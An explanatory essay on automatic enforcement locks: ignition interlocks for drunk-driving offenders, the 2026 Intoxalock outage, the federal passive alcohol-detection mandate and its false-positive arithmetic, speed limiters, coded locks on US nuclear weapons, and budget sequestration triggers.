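An earlier study of Washington suggests that an order can reduce reoffending even if most drivers don't install a device. In June 2004, the state extended its interlock requirement to first offenders with blood alcohol below 0.15. The share of these offenders who installed an interlock rose from between 3 and 6 percent to about a third. Of all these offenders arrested in the spring of 2006, 9.3 percent reoffended within two years, about 12 percent below the 10.6 percent expected from earlier trends.

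The devices alone could plausibly produce a reduction of this size. If the law put interlocks in the cars of an extra 30 percent of these offenders for one of the two years, and the devices cut their reoffending by two thirds while installed, reoffending in the whole group would fall by about 10 percent. Part of the reduction may instead come from deterrence, or from the greater caution of drivers who obey the order.

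The researchers also estimated that if every one of these first offenders had installed a device, reoffending could have fallen to 5.3 percent. This assumes that each additional installation would reduce reoffending as much as the earlier ones did. It might reduce it more if the people who refuse are the most dangerous drivers, but it would make no difference for someone who has already stopped driving. The study also found that a growing share of first offenders were convicted of negligent driving, which did not carry an interlock requirement. Installation rates don't capture this way of avoiding the order.

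California's results are less encouraging. According to the Senate committee, four counties required first offenders to install interlocks to get a restricted licence between 2010 and 2016. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found no sign that drunk-driving convictions fell in those counties. Participants reoffended less than other offenders, though for first offenders the difference shrank over time. They also had substantially more crashes than drivers whose licences stayed suspended, which the DMV thought might cancel much of the benefit.

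Besides the extra driving, retests on the road may have added to the crashes. The committee cites a 2019 New York Times review that found dozens of collisions involving interlocks. One driver in Pennsylvania blew so hard that he blacked out and hit a tree. In 2010, federal regulators drafted guidance that would have had drivers pull over before taking retests, but they left the matter to the states when manufacturers and others objected.

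A later evaluation of California's statewide programme, from December 2024, found that drivers who installed a device reoffended less, but that the programme's overall effect was small, partly because so few drivers installed one. Of 50,187 first offenders convicted in 2020, 19.3 percent installed a device. Most first offenders were not ordered to, because California leaves that decision to the judge for a first offence.

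### State laws in 2026

Washington is one of 31 states that require interlocks for all offenders, according to The Spokesman-Review. Until Colorado tightened its rules in 2026, a first offender there could either install a device or lose the licence for nine months. EIN Presswire's *Paschal, Jackson Bill to Prevent Drunk Driving Becomes Law*, a press release from the new law's sponsors, says that first offenders must now hold an interlock-restricted licence during their suspension and for nine months after they get their licence back. The law also removes a two-month wait before they can start and halves the monthly fee for drivers below 150 percent of the poverty level.

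The sponsors say the requirement covers people convicted of driving under the influence of drugs as well as alcohol. A breath-alcohol sensor can't detect cannabis or opioids, so it would test drivers who use only drugs for the wrong substance.

A similar proposal failed in California. The bill AB 366 only extended the state's existing pilot programme to 2033, according to the California DMV's *DMV Highlights New Laws in 2026* (2025). Under that programme, interlocks are mandatory for repeat offenders and for those who injure someone, and a judge may order one for up to six months after a first offence without injury. Some press reports wrongly suggest that the state already requires interlocks for all DUI offenders. SlashGear's *This State's Expanded 'Ignition' Law Could Leave Drivers Facing $5K Fines*, for example, reported that AB 366 had introduced this requirement from January 2026.

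AB 1830 would have changed this by making interlocks mandatory after a first alcohol conviction from 2031. The state Assembly passed it 74 to 0 in May 2026. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee amended it, and LAist's *California lawmakers gut bill to require in-car breathalyzers* (2026) reported that the new text effectively removed the requirement for first offenders. Committee staff had raised concerns about cost. Opponents of earlier bills had also argued that the requirement would penalise poor offenders and that the DMV's computers were too old to handle it. LegiScan's *CA AB1830* (2026) shows the bill waiting for a Senate floor vote on 19 August. Police1's *Calif. passes bills to harshen DUI penalties, but ignition interlock requirement fails* (2026) confirms that the first-offender requirement did not pass.

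Governor Gavin Newsom signed four other drunk-driving bills instead. According to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom signs 4 new California DUI laws; advocates want more*, they rely mainly on heavier penalties, including felony charges for a third offence within ten years. These penalties apply only after police catch the driver.

### The Intoxalock outage

Drivers who obey an interlock order can still be locked out when sober. This happened in March 2026 to many customers of Intoxalock, an Iowa company that supplies the devices across the United States, after a cyberattack on 14 March disrupted its computer systems. According to the company, hackers were overloading its servers (WSOC-TV, 2026).

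The devices in the cars still tested breath and let engines start, but service centres could no longer calibrate them, and an interlock keeps the engine off once its calibration date has passed. A driver whose date fell during the outage could give a clean sample and still be unable to start the car. The attack also stopped new installations, so some offenders who wanted to comply had to wait or find another supplier.

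Intoxalock (2026) announced a partial remedy on its status page on 18 March. Service centres could now extend a device's calibration date by ten days, and the company would pay for towing. Gadget Review's *Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had written new software for the calibration equipment while consulting state regulators. Drivers had apparently waited four days because the company had no such override ready.

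The extension was at first unavailable in Massachusetts, Maine, Tennessee and Washington, and for some newer devices in Pennsylvania, according to a list in WSOC-TV's report. A later notice from Intoxalock excluded only Michigan and Washington and gave Tennessee drivers until 24 March. The company restored its systems on the evening of 22 March. Drivers who had missed a calibration and could not get the extension then had to have their cars taken to a service centre.

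Nobody has published a count of the drivers affected, but figures in Connecticut Public's *CT drivers caught up in cyberattack on breathalyzer company* (2026) allow a rough estimate for that state. The company had about 6,000 customers there and said, a week after the attack, that 7 to 10 percent of them would have needed a calibration since it began. That is 420 to 600 people. The number may be too low, because some Connecticut drivers must calibrate every 25 to 30 days. If every customer did, about a quarter of them, or 1,400 to 1,700 people, would have come due in a week. The estimate could also be too high, because some of those who came due after 18 March got the extension and kept driving. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) put the national figure at "thousands", which is plausible if hundreds were due in Connecticut alone.

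The devices were designed to keep the car locked after a missed service visit, because otherwise an offender could end the restriction by staying away. That rule makes sense when the driver misses the appointment, but in March the supplier was at fault and the drivers could do nothing about it.

The ten-day extension was a compromise between failing closed and failing open. Drivers still had to pass the breath test, but they could calibrate the device later, which meant a slightly less accurate sensor and a delay before officials read the log. That is a small risk compared with leaving sober people unable to get to work. Such an extension would also give offenders little reason to cause an outage, since they would still have to pass the test. Intoxalock and the states could have agreed in advance to grant one whenever the company's servers fail.

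A central server failure can wrongly lock out every driver whose calibration falls due that week, whereas a faulty sensor usually locks out only one. Some of those drivers may also face legal consequences. Intoxalock warned Tennessee customers that missing the 24 March deadline could mean restarting the whole interlock programme. In Washington, where the company offered no extension, the law does not count days without a calibrated device towards completing the order.

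## Alcohol detection and speed limiters in ordinary cars

An interlock order follows a conviction, whereas a lock in every new car would test people who have done nothing wrong. Because sober trips vastly outnumber drunk ones, false triggers can become the main drawback, though they are a fairly small problem in a programme for offenders. Most of the people restricted by the lock can also vote against it.

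Because of a federal safety standard, most new cars in the United States in 1974 would not start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the engine from starting. Many owners disconnected the system, and by the end of the year Congress had barred federal regulators from requiring it.

### What Congress ordered in 2021

Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law is another attempt, this time aimed at alcohol. Its supporters call it the HALT Drunk Driving Act, after the Abbas family of Michigan, five of whom died in 2019 when a driver at almost four times the legal limit hit their car. The section requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, to write a standard for new passenger vehicles.

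NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, sets out the legal definition. The technology must monitor how someone drives and identify possible impairment, detect a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must then be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". It must also work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. That rules out the interlock used for offenders, which requires the driver to blow into a tube. Passive breath sensing is harder because the sensor must distinguish a sober driver's breath from that of drunk passengers.

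The law set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for the final standard. By then NHTSA had only issued an advance notice, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), which asks the public for information before any rule is proposed. The notice drew more than 3,000 comments. The law allows an extension of up to three years, but the 2026 report gives no date for a rule. In September 2025 two of the law's supporters in Congress, Dingell and Lujan (2025), wrote to NHTSA's new head urging full implementation.

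NHTSA's main reason for the delay is that it has found no product on the market that detects drunkenness both passively and accurately. It has worked with carmakers since 2008 on breath and touch sensors. Several states have tried a breath sensor in their own vehicles, but drivers still have to direct a breath at this version. Most cameras that monitor drivers are designed to detect drowsiness or inattention rather than drunkenness. The agency also needs a test that every manufacturer can repeat with the same result, so it has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's exhalation, but it has no production cars with alcohol sensors on which to try the device.

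NHTSA also hasn't settled what the car should do when it detects impairment. Keeping a parked car from moving is probably safe. If the system detects impairment only after the car is on the road, stopping it in its lane could cause a crash, which is why an offender's interlock doesn't cut the engine after a failed retest. The agency is also studying a milder response, a dashboard warning light, and sought approval for the research in a notice with comments due in February 2026.

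### How rare violations multiply false triggers

An alcohol sensor with a low error rate can still block many sober drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers make a million trips and are impaired on 1,000 of them. A sensor that catches 95 percent of impaired drivers and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of sober ones would stop 950 impaired trips and miss 50. It would also block 999 of the 999,000 sober trips, so sober drivers would account for more than half of the blocked trips.

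The table varies the rate of wrong blocks and keeps everything else the same.

| Sober drivers wrongly blocked | Sober drivers stopped | Drunk drivers stopped | Share of stopped drivers who are drunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 950 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 950 | 99% |

If *p* is the share of trips with an impaired driver, *s* the share of impaired drivers that the sensor catches and *f* the share of sober drivers it wrongly blocks, then the share of stopped drivers who are impaired is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share is higher for a device used by offenders because *p* is higher. If offenders tried to drive while impaired on one trip in 50, about 95 percent of the drivers stopped by the sensor with a 0.1 percent error rate would be impaired.

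Real American figures are less favourable than the invented ones. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or about one trip in 1,800. It warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. This looks too low, since 0.1 percent of 227 billion is 227 million, or roughly one error a year for every licensed driver in the country. The carmakers' trade association also gave a figure that looks too low, against its own interests. *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, in The Independent, reports that the association told regulators that false positives on one trip in 10,000 could trouble "thousands" of sober drivers each day. NHTSA's count of trips would put the number at about 62,000.

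Letting drivers retake a failed test would correct most random errors, but many errors would repeat. If all errors were random, a car in the invented example that locked only after two failed tests would wrongly stop about one sober driver instead of 999, and would still stop about 900 drunk ones. But a camera that mistakes a drooping eyelid for drunkenness will probably do so both times, and again the next morning. Breath and touch sensors would make most of their mistakes near the legal limit, where NHTSA considers current error rates unacceptable. Wrongly stopping someone who has had two glasses of wine is less serious than stopping someone with a neurological condition who has had none.

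A sensor with a 0.1 percent error rate could still do more good than harm. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver at or above the legal limit. A system in every car that prevented 95 percent of those deaths would save about 11,800 lives a year. That is probably optimistic, though IIHS also expects more than 10,000. There would then be about 19,000 wrong lockouts for each life saved. NHTSA values a death at about $14.1 million, so the average wrong lockout would have to cost more than $700 to outweigh the value of the lives saved. A taxi fare or a late start at work costs much less. But some lockouts would happen in emergencies, and if one in 19,000 wrong lockouts led to a death, the system would cause as many deaths as it prevented.

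### The "kill switch" dispute

Nothing in section 24220 provides for government control of cars, but opponents in Congress have mostly attacked the law as a government "kill switch", and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that cars could "be controlled by the government". MADD (2026) points out that the law authorises no remote shutdown, location tracking or sharing of driver data. Even The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column against the mandate, agrees that the law gives the police no button to stop people's cars.

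MADD's answer on privacy is weaker than it sounds. Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech* reports that the section does not address data collection. It therefore doesn't stop a carmaker from keeping what the camera records. The claim by the head of the distillers' trade group that "there is no switch" is true only of a remote switch, because the law does require cars that can prevent someone from driving.

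Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky has a better objection, which doesn't depend on remote control. He imagines a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to miss a neighbour's pet and whose car then classifies her as impaired. In The Blaze's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026), he asks how she would appeal, and whether she would press a button or talk to an AI. NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule, so it has no answer.

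Massie's attempt to cut off the law's funding failed in the House in January 2026 by 268 votes to 164, with 57 Republicans voting against it and four Democrats in favour. Other Republicans then tried to repeal the law. In April, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026) proposed adding a one-sentence repeal to a surveillance bill, and in May Burlison (2026) offered nearly the same sentence to the House Transportation Committee. According to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch,'* Representative Scott Perry was in July pushing a separate bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act.

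The opponents' main success came on 3 June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny money for the rulemaking and specify instead that the transport secretary "may study" the technology. These provisions take effect only if Congress enacts them in a spending law. In early December negotiators were still discussing a stopgap to replace funding that ran out on the 11th, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. The House never voted on the Transportation Committee's highway bill, and another extension of the existing law would probably push the subject into 2027, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms*.

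At the end of 2026 the order was still law, but according to the latest reports the agency had not yet proposed a rule. Repeal now looks less likely, because Democrats gained 47 House seats in the November election and almost all House Democrats had voted in January to keep the funding. A rule may still be years away, and carmakers would then get two to three years to comply. Even a standard issued in November 2027, at the end of the permitted extension, would not apply to new cars before late 2029.

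### Speed limiters

Speed is easier to measure than drunkenness, because every car already has a speedometer. The harder part of intelligent speed assistance, as these systems are usually called, is determining the legal limit. A camera behind the windscreen reads roadside signs, and satellite positioning lets the car look up the limit on a digital map. The camera can miss a sign behind a lorry or read one meant for the exit lane, and the map may not include recent roadworks. Many cars use both sources, which helps when one is missing, but the software needs a rule for when they disagree.

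Systems vary widely in how strictly they enforce the speed limit. A warning system beeps or shakes the pedal but leaves the speed to the driver. An overridable limiter holds back engine power at the limit, but the driver can go faster by pressing the pedal harder or using a button. A hard cap has no override. These systems usually act on the accelerator, not the brakes, so a car may still speed up downhill.

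The European Union has required a mild form of speed limiter in new car models since July 2022 and in all newly registered cars since July 2024. Manufacturers may choose whether it responds to speeding with a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or an automatic reduction in speed. The driver can override any of these or switch the system off for the journey, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. Some drivers who dislike it turn it off every day.

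American legislatures have instead chosen stricter limiters for a few drivers. The District of Columbia acted first, in 2024, with a programme for people convicted of dangerous driving. Virginia's law, in force since July 2026, lets courts order a limiter rather than suspend a speeder's licence. Washington State passed a similar law in 2025, effective in 2029, that lets drivers exceed the limit up to three times a month for emergencies. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a milder bill in 2024 that would only have required new cars to warn drivers going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit.

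The state programmes are too new to have shown any effect on crashes, and they share the interlock's main weakness, since a driver can borrow another car. Estimates for universal limiters come from models. In *Intelligent speed adaptation* (2005), Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate predicted that a hard cap on every vehicle in Britain would prevent 20 percent of injury crashes and 37 percent of fatal ones. They expected roughly half as much from systems that drivers could ignore. These estimates depend on an assumed link between speed and crashes, and nobody has tested a hard cap on a whole country. In a later British trial of an overridable limiter, by Frank Lai and Carsten, drivers tended to override it on the roads where they needed it most, which gives some reason for caution about such systems.

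New York City has tested speed limiters on its own vehicles since 2022. It began with 50 vehicles from several agencies. The limiters kept them to the local speed limit, but drivers could press a button to go faster briefly. The city reported that over about 133,000 miles, the vehicles stayed within their set speeds 99 percent of the time and hard braking fell by 36 percent. The 99 percent figure means little without a comparison, because cars in Manhattan traffic can rarely speed anyway.

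A later, more informative evaluation with the US transport department's Volpe Center used more vehicles. It found that the share of driving time spent more than 11 miles per hour over the limit fell by about 64 percent. That is a large drop in the most dangerous kind of speeding, and it happened even though drivers could override the limiter. But the drivers were city employees in city vehicles, and their employer could see how they drove and discipline them for it. Private owners would probably press the override button more often. The drop in speeding also doesn't show that deaths fell.

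### Should the law make an offence impossible?

Legal scholars were debating such devices well before Congress acted. Edward Cheng's *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006) argued for "structural" laws, which shape behavior through the physical or technical environment, or what Lessig called architecture. Speeding is a good example. Most drivers speed and the police can stop only a few, so officers have wide discretion over whom to pull over. People also get used to breaking the law. A speed bump or a limiter applies to every driver alike. Cheng thought legislators too often chose prohibitions when a structural law would work better.

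Michael Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) uses passive alcohol detection in cars as a leading example. If a government can prevent a deadly crime, it seems perverse to wait for the crash and then prosecute, and Rich asks what could outweigh that reason for prevention. The philosopher of law Roger Brownsword worries more about the cumulative effect of such measures. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he describes a shift from rules about what people ought to do to "technological management", which determines what they can do. In one of his examples, a golf cart stops working when someone drives it where the club doesn't allow carts. The members no longer damage the course, but they also lose the chance to show that they would have respected it anyway.

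Politicians object most often that the technology could leave people unable to drive in an emergency. Representative Keith Self of Texas asks people to imagine a woman trying to flee an attacker in a car that wrongly detects impairment, or an injured farmer whose truck won't start. MADD replies that the law affects only people who choose to drive drunk or high, which assumes the sensor is always accurate. Still, both people in Self's examples are sober, so a more accurate sensor would help them.

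An alcohol lock could stop a woman who has drunk four glasses of wine from driving away from an attacker. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity for someone like her, so a court can hear what happened and acquit her, but the lock stops the car before anyone can hear her reasons. An override would let her escape, but a man leaving a bar could also use it if he had persuaded himself that he urgently needed to get home. When the override is used, the car could start at reduced speed and store a record that the driver must later explain. Somebody would then have to read the record, and the law's supporters say it does not involve that kind of data sharing. Without a record, though, the driver faces no consequences for using the override, and the lock becomes little more than a warning.

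The value of being able to disobey a law depends heavily on which law it is. People have broken unjust laws in public to get them changed, and a device that made this impossible would protect bad laws along with good ones, but nobody drives drunk as a protest. Brownsword's concern about moral choice is also weak here, because an alcohol detector takes nothing from a person who would never drive drunk except some credit for restraint, while a drunk driver may kill other people on the road. Drivers also keep plenty of other chances to behave well or badly.

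Some speed limits are too low, and American engineers have long considered how fast most drivers go when setting them. If every car had a limiter that drivers couldn't override, nobody would exceed a badly chosen limit, and engineers would lose that evidence. Drivers could still complain, but officials would have less reason to notice. This is a good argument for letting drivers override the limiter, but not for giving someone with three reckless-driving convictions the same override as everyone else.

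Errors are a stronger objection to blocking drivers than to punishing them, because a wrongly blocked driver is stuck without the hearing that an accused driver gets before a penalty. Defenders can fairly reply that a lockout is not a conviction and usually does much less harm. That holds if lockouts are rare and short, and if someone can quickly fix a car that repeatedly locks out the same person by mistake. It also assumes that the grounds for a lockout stay the same. Once every car has a mechanism that can prevent it from starting, a later legislature could extend its use to unpaid fines or expired insurance at little extra cost, even though the original justification, that drunk drivers kill people, would not apply.

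## Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with a coded lock called a permissive action link (PAL). A PAL is an interlock, like the breath-test device in an offender's car, but it opens with a code that a superior sends to the crew when they are allowed to use the weapon. The government that installed the locks also keeps the codes, so PALs are a good test case for whether a lock can restrain a state.

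### A coded switch inside the weapon

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that allow authorised use of a weapon and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) distinguishes a permissive action link (PAL), which is part of the weapon, from a control system on the missile that carries it. If thieves removed a warhead from its missile, a PAL would still protect it, but a lock on the missile would not.

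The first PALs were five-digit mechanical combination locks, according to Bellovin's *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*. The latest take six or twelve digits and disable the warhead after too many wrong codes. Without that limit, a thief with enough time could try all one million six-digit codes. With a limit of, say, ten tries, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 100,000. But a frightened crew that keeps mistyping the right code could disable its own weapon.

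Slides by Bellovin (2004) quote a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Outsiders can't check how hard it is because the designs are secret, and Bellovin says only that the locks "supposedly" cannot be bypassed.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of the laboratory that developed the PAL, recounts that the Eisenhower administration shared nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. The weapons were supposed to stay in American custody, but by 1960 some allied fighter-bombers stood on alert with American bombs already attached, and the custodian might be a single soldier with a rifle.

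Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases late that year. According to a Sandia documentary cited by Burr (2014), a senior scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised an American soldier in West Germany to shoot at the bombs on German aircraft if he ever feared that someone was about to misuse them. The committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of such bombs, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. That article reprints a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

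President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to install PALs, the National Security Archive reports. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the memo behind this decision, in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims in order of technical difficulty:

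1. stopping a lone psychotic from using a weapon
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already gave some protection against a lone psychotic. Full protection against seizure would have to wait until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

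Wiesner also gave Kennedy five options for which weapons to fit with locks. The narrowest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which added the weapons of American forces in Europe, including those based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner's memo estimated that this work would be finished in about August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

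Historians disagree somewhat about whom the locks were meant to stop. Bellovin argued in 2004 that PALs were meant to prevent allies or invading troops from using captured weapons, and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. He is probably right about the original motive, but Wiesner's memo explicitly mentions American forces, and Kennedy's option covered weapons that no ally would handle. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) defines the problem more broadly, to include accidents, terrorists, allies and battlefield commanders acting on their own.

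### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories says that accidents, equipment failure, human mistakes and malicious intent must never set one off. These requirements conflict because almost any safeguard against wrongful or accidental detonation also makes the weapon a little harder to use when ordered.

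Suppose a lock stops nine out of ten unauthorised attempts but also fails to open for an authorised crew 1 percent of the time. Three such locks working independently would let through one unauthorised attempt in a thousand, but they would also stop an authorised crew about 3 percent of the time. The extra locks reduce missed violations but increase false triggers, and a false trigger during a nuclear attack could prevent a country from retaliating.

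The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and gave readiness priority. Wiesner replied that the locks were so simple that they would not make the weapons less reliable. Getting the code to the crew was harder, but he thought it should be possible wherever a headquarters could send the order to fire.

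Sending the unlock code in the same message as the order to fire works well if crews may fire only on an order. It doesn't help a commander who has lost contact with Washington and is supposed to fire anyway. Eisenhower had given several commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they had no time to ask. The argument about locks was therefore partly about whether officers should keep that freedom.

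Some of the resistance was personal. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals considered Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. The device's developers first called it a "Prohibited" or "Prescribed" Action Link (accounts differ), then changed the word to "Permissive", which they hoped would sound less restrictive to the military.

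A permissive action link protects a weapon mainly before the president authorises its use. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the danger of unauthorised launches grows after a first limited strike, when commanders need flexibility and tight control is hardest to maintain. In a report listed by the Institute for Security and Technology, the political scientist Vipin Narang concludes that every state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, whoever has the formal authority, so a country can choose only how late to do it.

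The officers of a British missile submarine can launch its weapons without a code from London. Britain relies instead on trust in the Royal Navy and on procedures that require several officers to act together. Doing without a code makes sense for a country that keeps its whole deterrent on a few submarines, because an enemy who destroyed London could otherwise destroy the codes too. But nothing technical would stop a group of officers who agreed to launch without orders. No British crew has done so, though we can't tell from that record whether the risk is negligible or just small. Kennedy's order also covered American weapons assigned to British forces, so he was not willing to rely on British procedures alone for those.

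### The dispute over eight zeros

A lock restrains a crew only if the crew doesn't have the code. Crews of the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, may have had the code for 15 years. The Minuteman lock was not strictly a PAL, because it controlled the launch of the missile and was not inside the warhead. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on fitting PALs to these missiles until a feasibility study was ready. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, later said that he had personally made sure the missiles got their locks.

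Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, disputed that the locks had any effect. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he claimed that Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had set every lock to 00000000 so that the code could not delay a wartime launch. Under the checklist, crews had to make sure that the panel showed only zeros. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him this, and asked who had authorised it.

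In 2014 the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had ever been 00000000. The military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable the missiles, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. The 1973 edition states that the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. That is consistent with the Air Force's denial, since zeros could have been the peacetime setting, with crews dialling a real code in wartime. But according to Blair, the launch checklist in the same manual has no step for entering a code. The 1978 edition includes one.

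Blair's best evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. It describes new equipment that would end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. The code would then arrive with the launch order. Blair chose these passages to defend his own claim, but he gives page numbers for them, and the military's reported denial does not explain why the change was necessary. He is probably right about the zeros. Even if he is wrong, the official history shows that crews had the code within reach until 1977.

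The reason for the change is less clear. Bellovin credits Blair, who had pressed the Air Force and Congress to act and in 1977 co-wrote an article about terrorists seizing missiles. According to the official history, Strategic Air Command wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty, which weakened the rule that two people must watch each other around nuclear weapons. The code made up for the sleeping officer, so some of the safety it added replaced a human check that the Air Force was giving up.

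### Whom the lock binds

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It cites permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for limiting how a state can use its weapons, but adds that a PAL restricts whether an individual can launch a weapon, "not whether the military as a whole is able to do so".

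The history of the locks supports this. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the codes, and that the government could, if necessary, release them to American custodians in the field and restore the earlier level of readiness. This was a selling point because the president would gain control over his subordinates without giving up any of his own options. Only people below the level that holds the codes need permission to use the weapons. A memo from the period, apparently by General Maxwell Taylor and now held by the National Security Archive, says that the developers needed to know where in the chain of command the code would be kept.

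A PAL restricts whoever lacks the codes, which may not be "the military as a whole". If only civilians held the codes, a PAL would bind every general. Bellovin writes that senior officers had access to the Minuteman codes, so that lock was meant to restrict the launch crews. Neither arrangement restricts the president. Blair (2018) warned that if a "demented commander-in-chief" started a nuclear war, nobody could veto or stop it. Officers might refuse the order, but that would be their own decision, and a PAL does nothing to encourage it. When the person giving the order can also have the lock opened, much of the remaining restraint comes from norms. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a report on presidential launch authority, has a section on "the fragility of norms".

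A lock can bind a state if another government controls it. The permissive action links (PALs) on bombs carried by West German aircraft bound West Germany because Washington kept the codes. A state that wanted to bind itself could, in principle, give another government a code or a key. A similar arrangement existed around 1960, when Britain hosted 60 American-built Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. Italy also wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive.

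Such a promise would have to cover every weapon that matters. The Thor arrangement gave London a veto over 60 missiles, but the United States had many other weapons that it could fire on its own authority. A state can also remove the locks from its own weapons. PALs are meant to resist thieves or enemy troops, who lack the plans and may have little time, but the government that built the weapon has the plans, the tools and all the time it needs.

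Patell and Guest conclude that PALs still support the idea that "credibly locking certain weapons is feasible". That is fair if the people who need convincing are on the key holder's side or are allies hosting the weapons. It is much less convincing for a rival government, which would have to know that the lock was real and switched on, and that there were no unlocked weapons elsewhere. Weapons designed so that their owner cannot strike first, which Patell and Guest also discuss, would have the same problem. If Blair's account is right, McNamara was wrong for years about the locks on missiles he was in charge of, and Soviet inspectors would have had far less access than he did.

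## Automatic budget cuts and AI companies' pledges to pause

A legislature can change or remove a trigger it sets for itself, but it has to do so publicly by passing a law, unlike a government that takes the locks off its own weapons. The US Congress has done this repeatedly since 1985, so it is possible to see how long such triggers last. More recently, some AI companies have written triggers for themselves, which they can change without anyone else's vote.

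### How a sequester works

Sequestration is the automatic cancellation of money that Congress has already granted. A law sets a target, such as a maximum deficit, and on a fixed date officials estimate whether the government will meet it. If it won't, they work out how much to cut and take the same percentage from every account that the law doesn't exempt. The president must then sign the order but cannot choose the amounts. The White House's *Sequestration Order for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reduces each account by the figure in a report from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office.

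The sequester is an automatic penalty, because Congress can still pass a tax cut or a spending bill that misses the target. Phil Gramm, one of the senators who designed the first version, said nobody had wanted the cuts to happen and the threat was supposed to force a compromise. A year without a sequester may therefore mean the threat worked, or that Congress found a way around it.

### The 1985 law and who pulls the trigger

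The first version was the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985. It required the deficit to fall from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991, with a $10 billion margin in the years between. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) sets out the yearly timetable. In August, OMB and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) jointly forecast the deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, reviewed the forecast and set the cuts. Congress then had until October, when the president's final order took effect, to find the savings some other way. Half the cuts fell on defence and half on other programmes.

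The act exempted Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and several other programmes, so their defenders had less reason to bargain. A programme that Congress had already trimmed could also be cut again because other programmes had overspent.

In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger in *Bowsher v. Synar*. Only Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and under the Constitution Congress may not carry out the laws it passes. The Court held that Congress had "retained control over the Act's execution" by giving the decision to an officer it could dismiss (quoted by Budget Counsel, a reference site on budget law). Congress kept that year's cuts by voting for them in the ordinary way.

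A second act, in 1987, gave the director of OMB, who works for the president, the power to trigger the cuts and left CBO to write an advisory report. This satisfied the Constitution, but a president who wants to avoid cuts benefits from an optimistic forecast. The act tried to limit this risk by requiring OMB to use CBO's technical methods and explain any differences.

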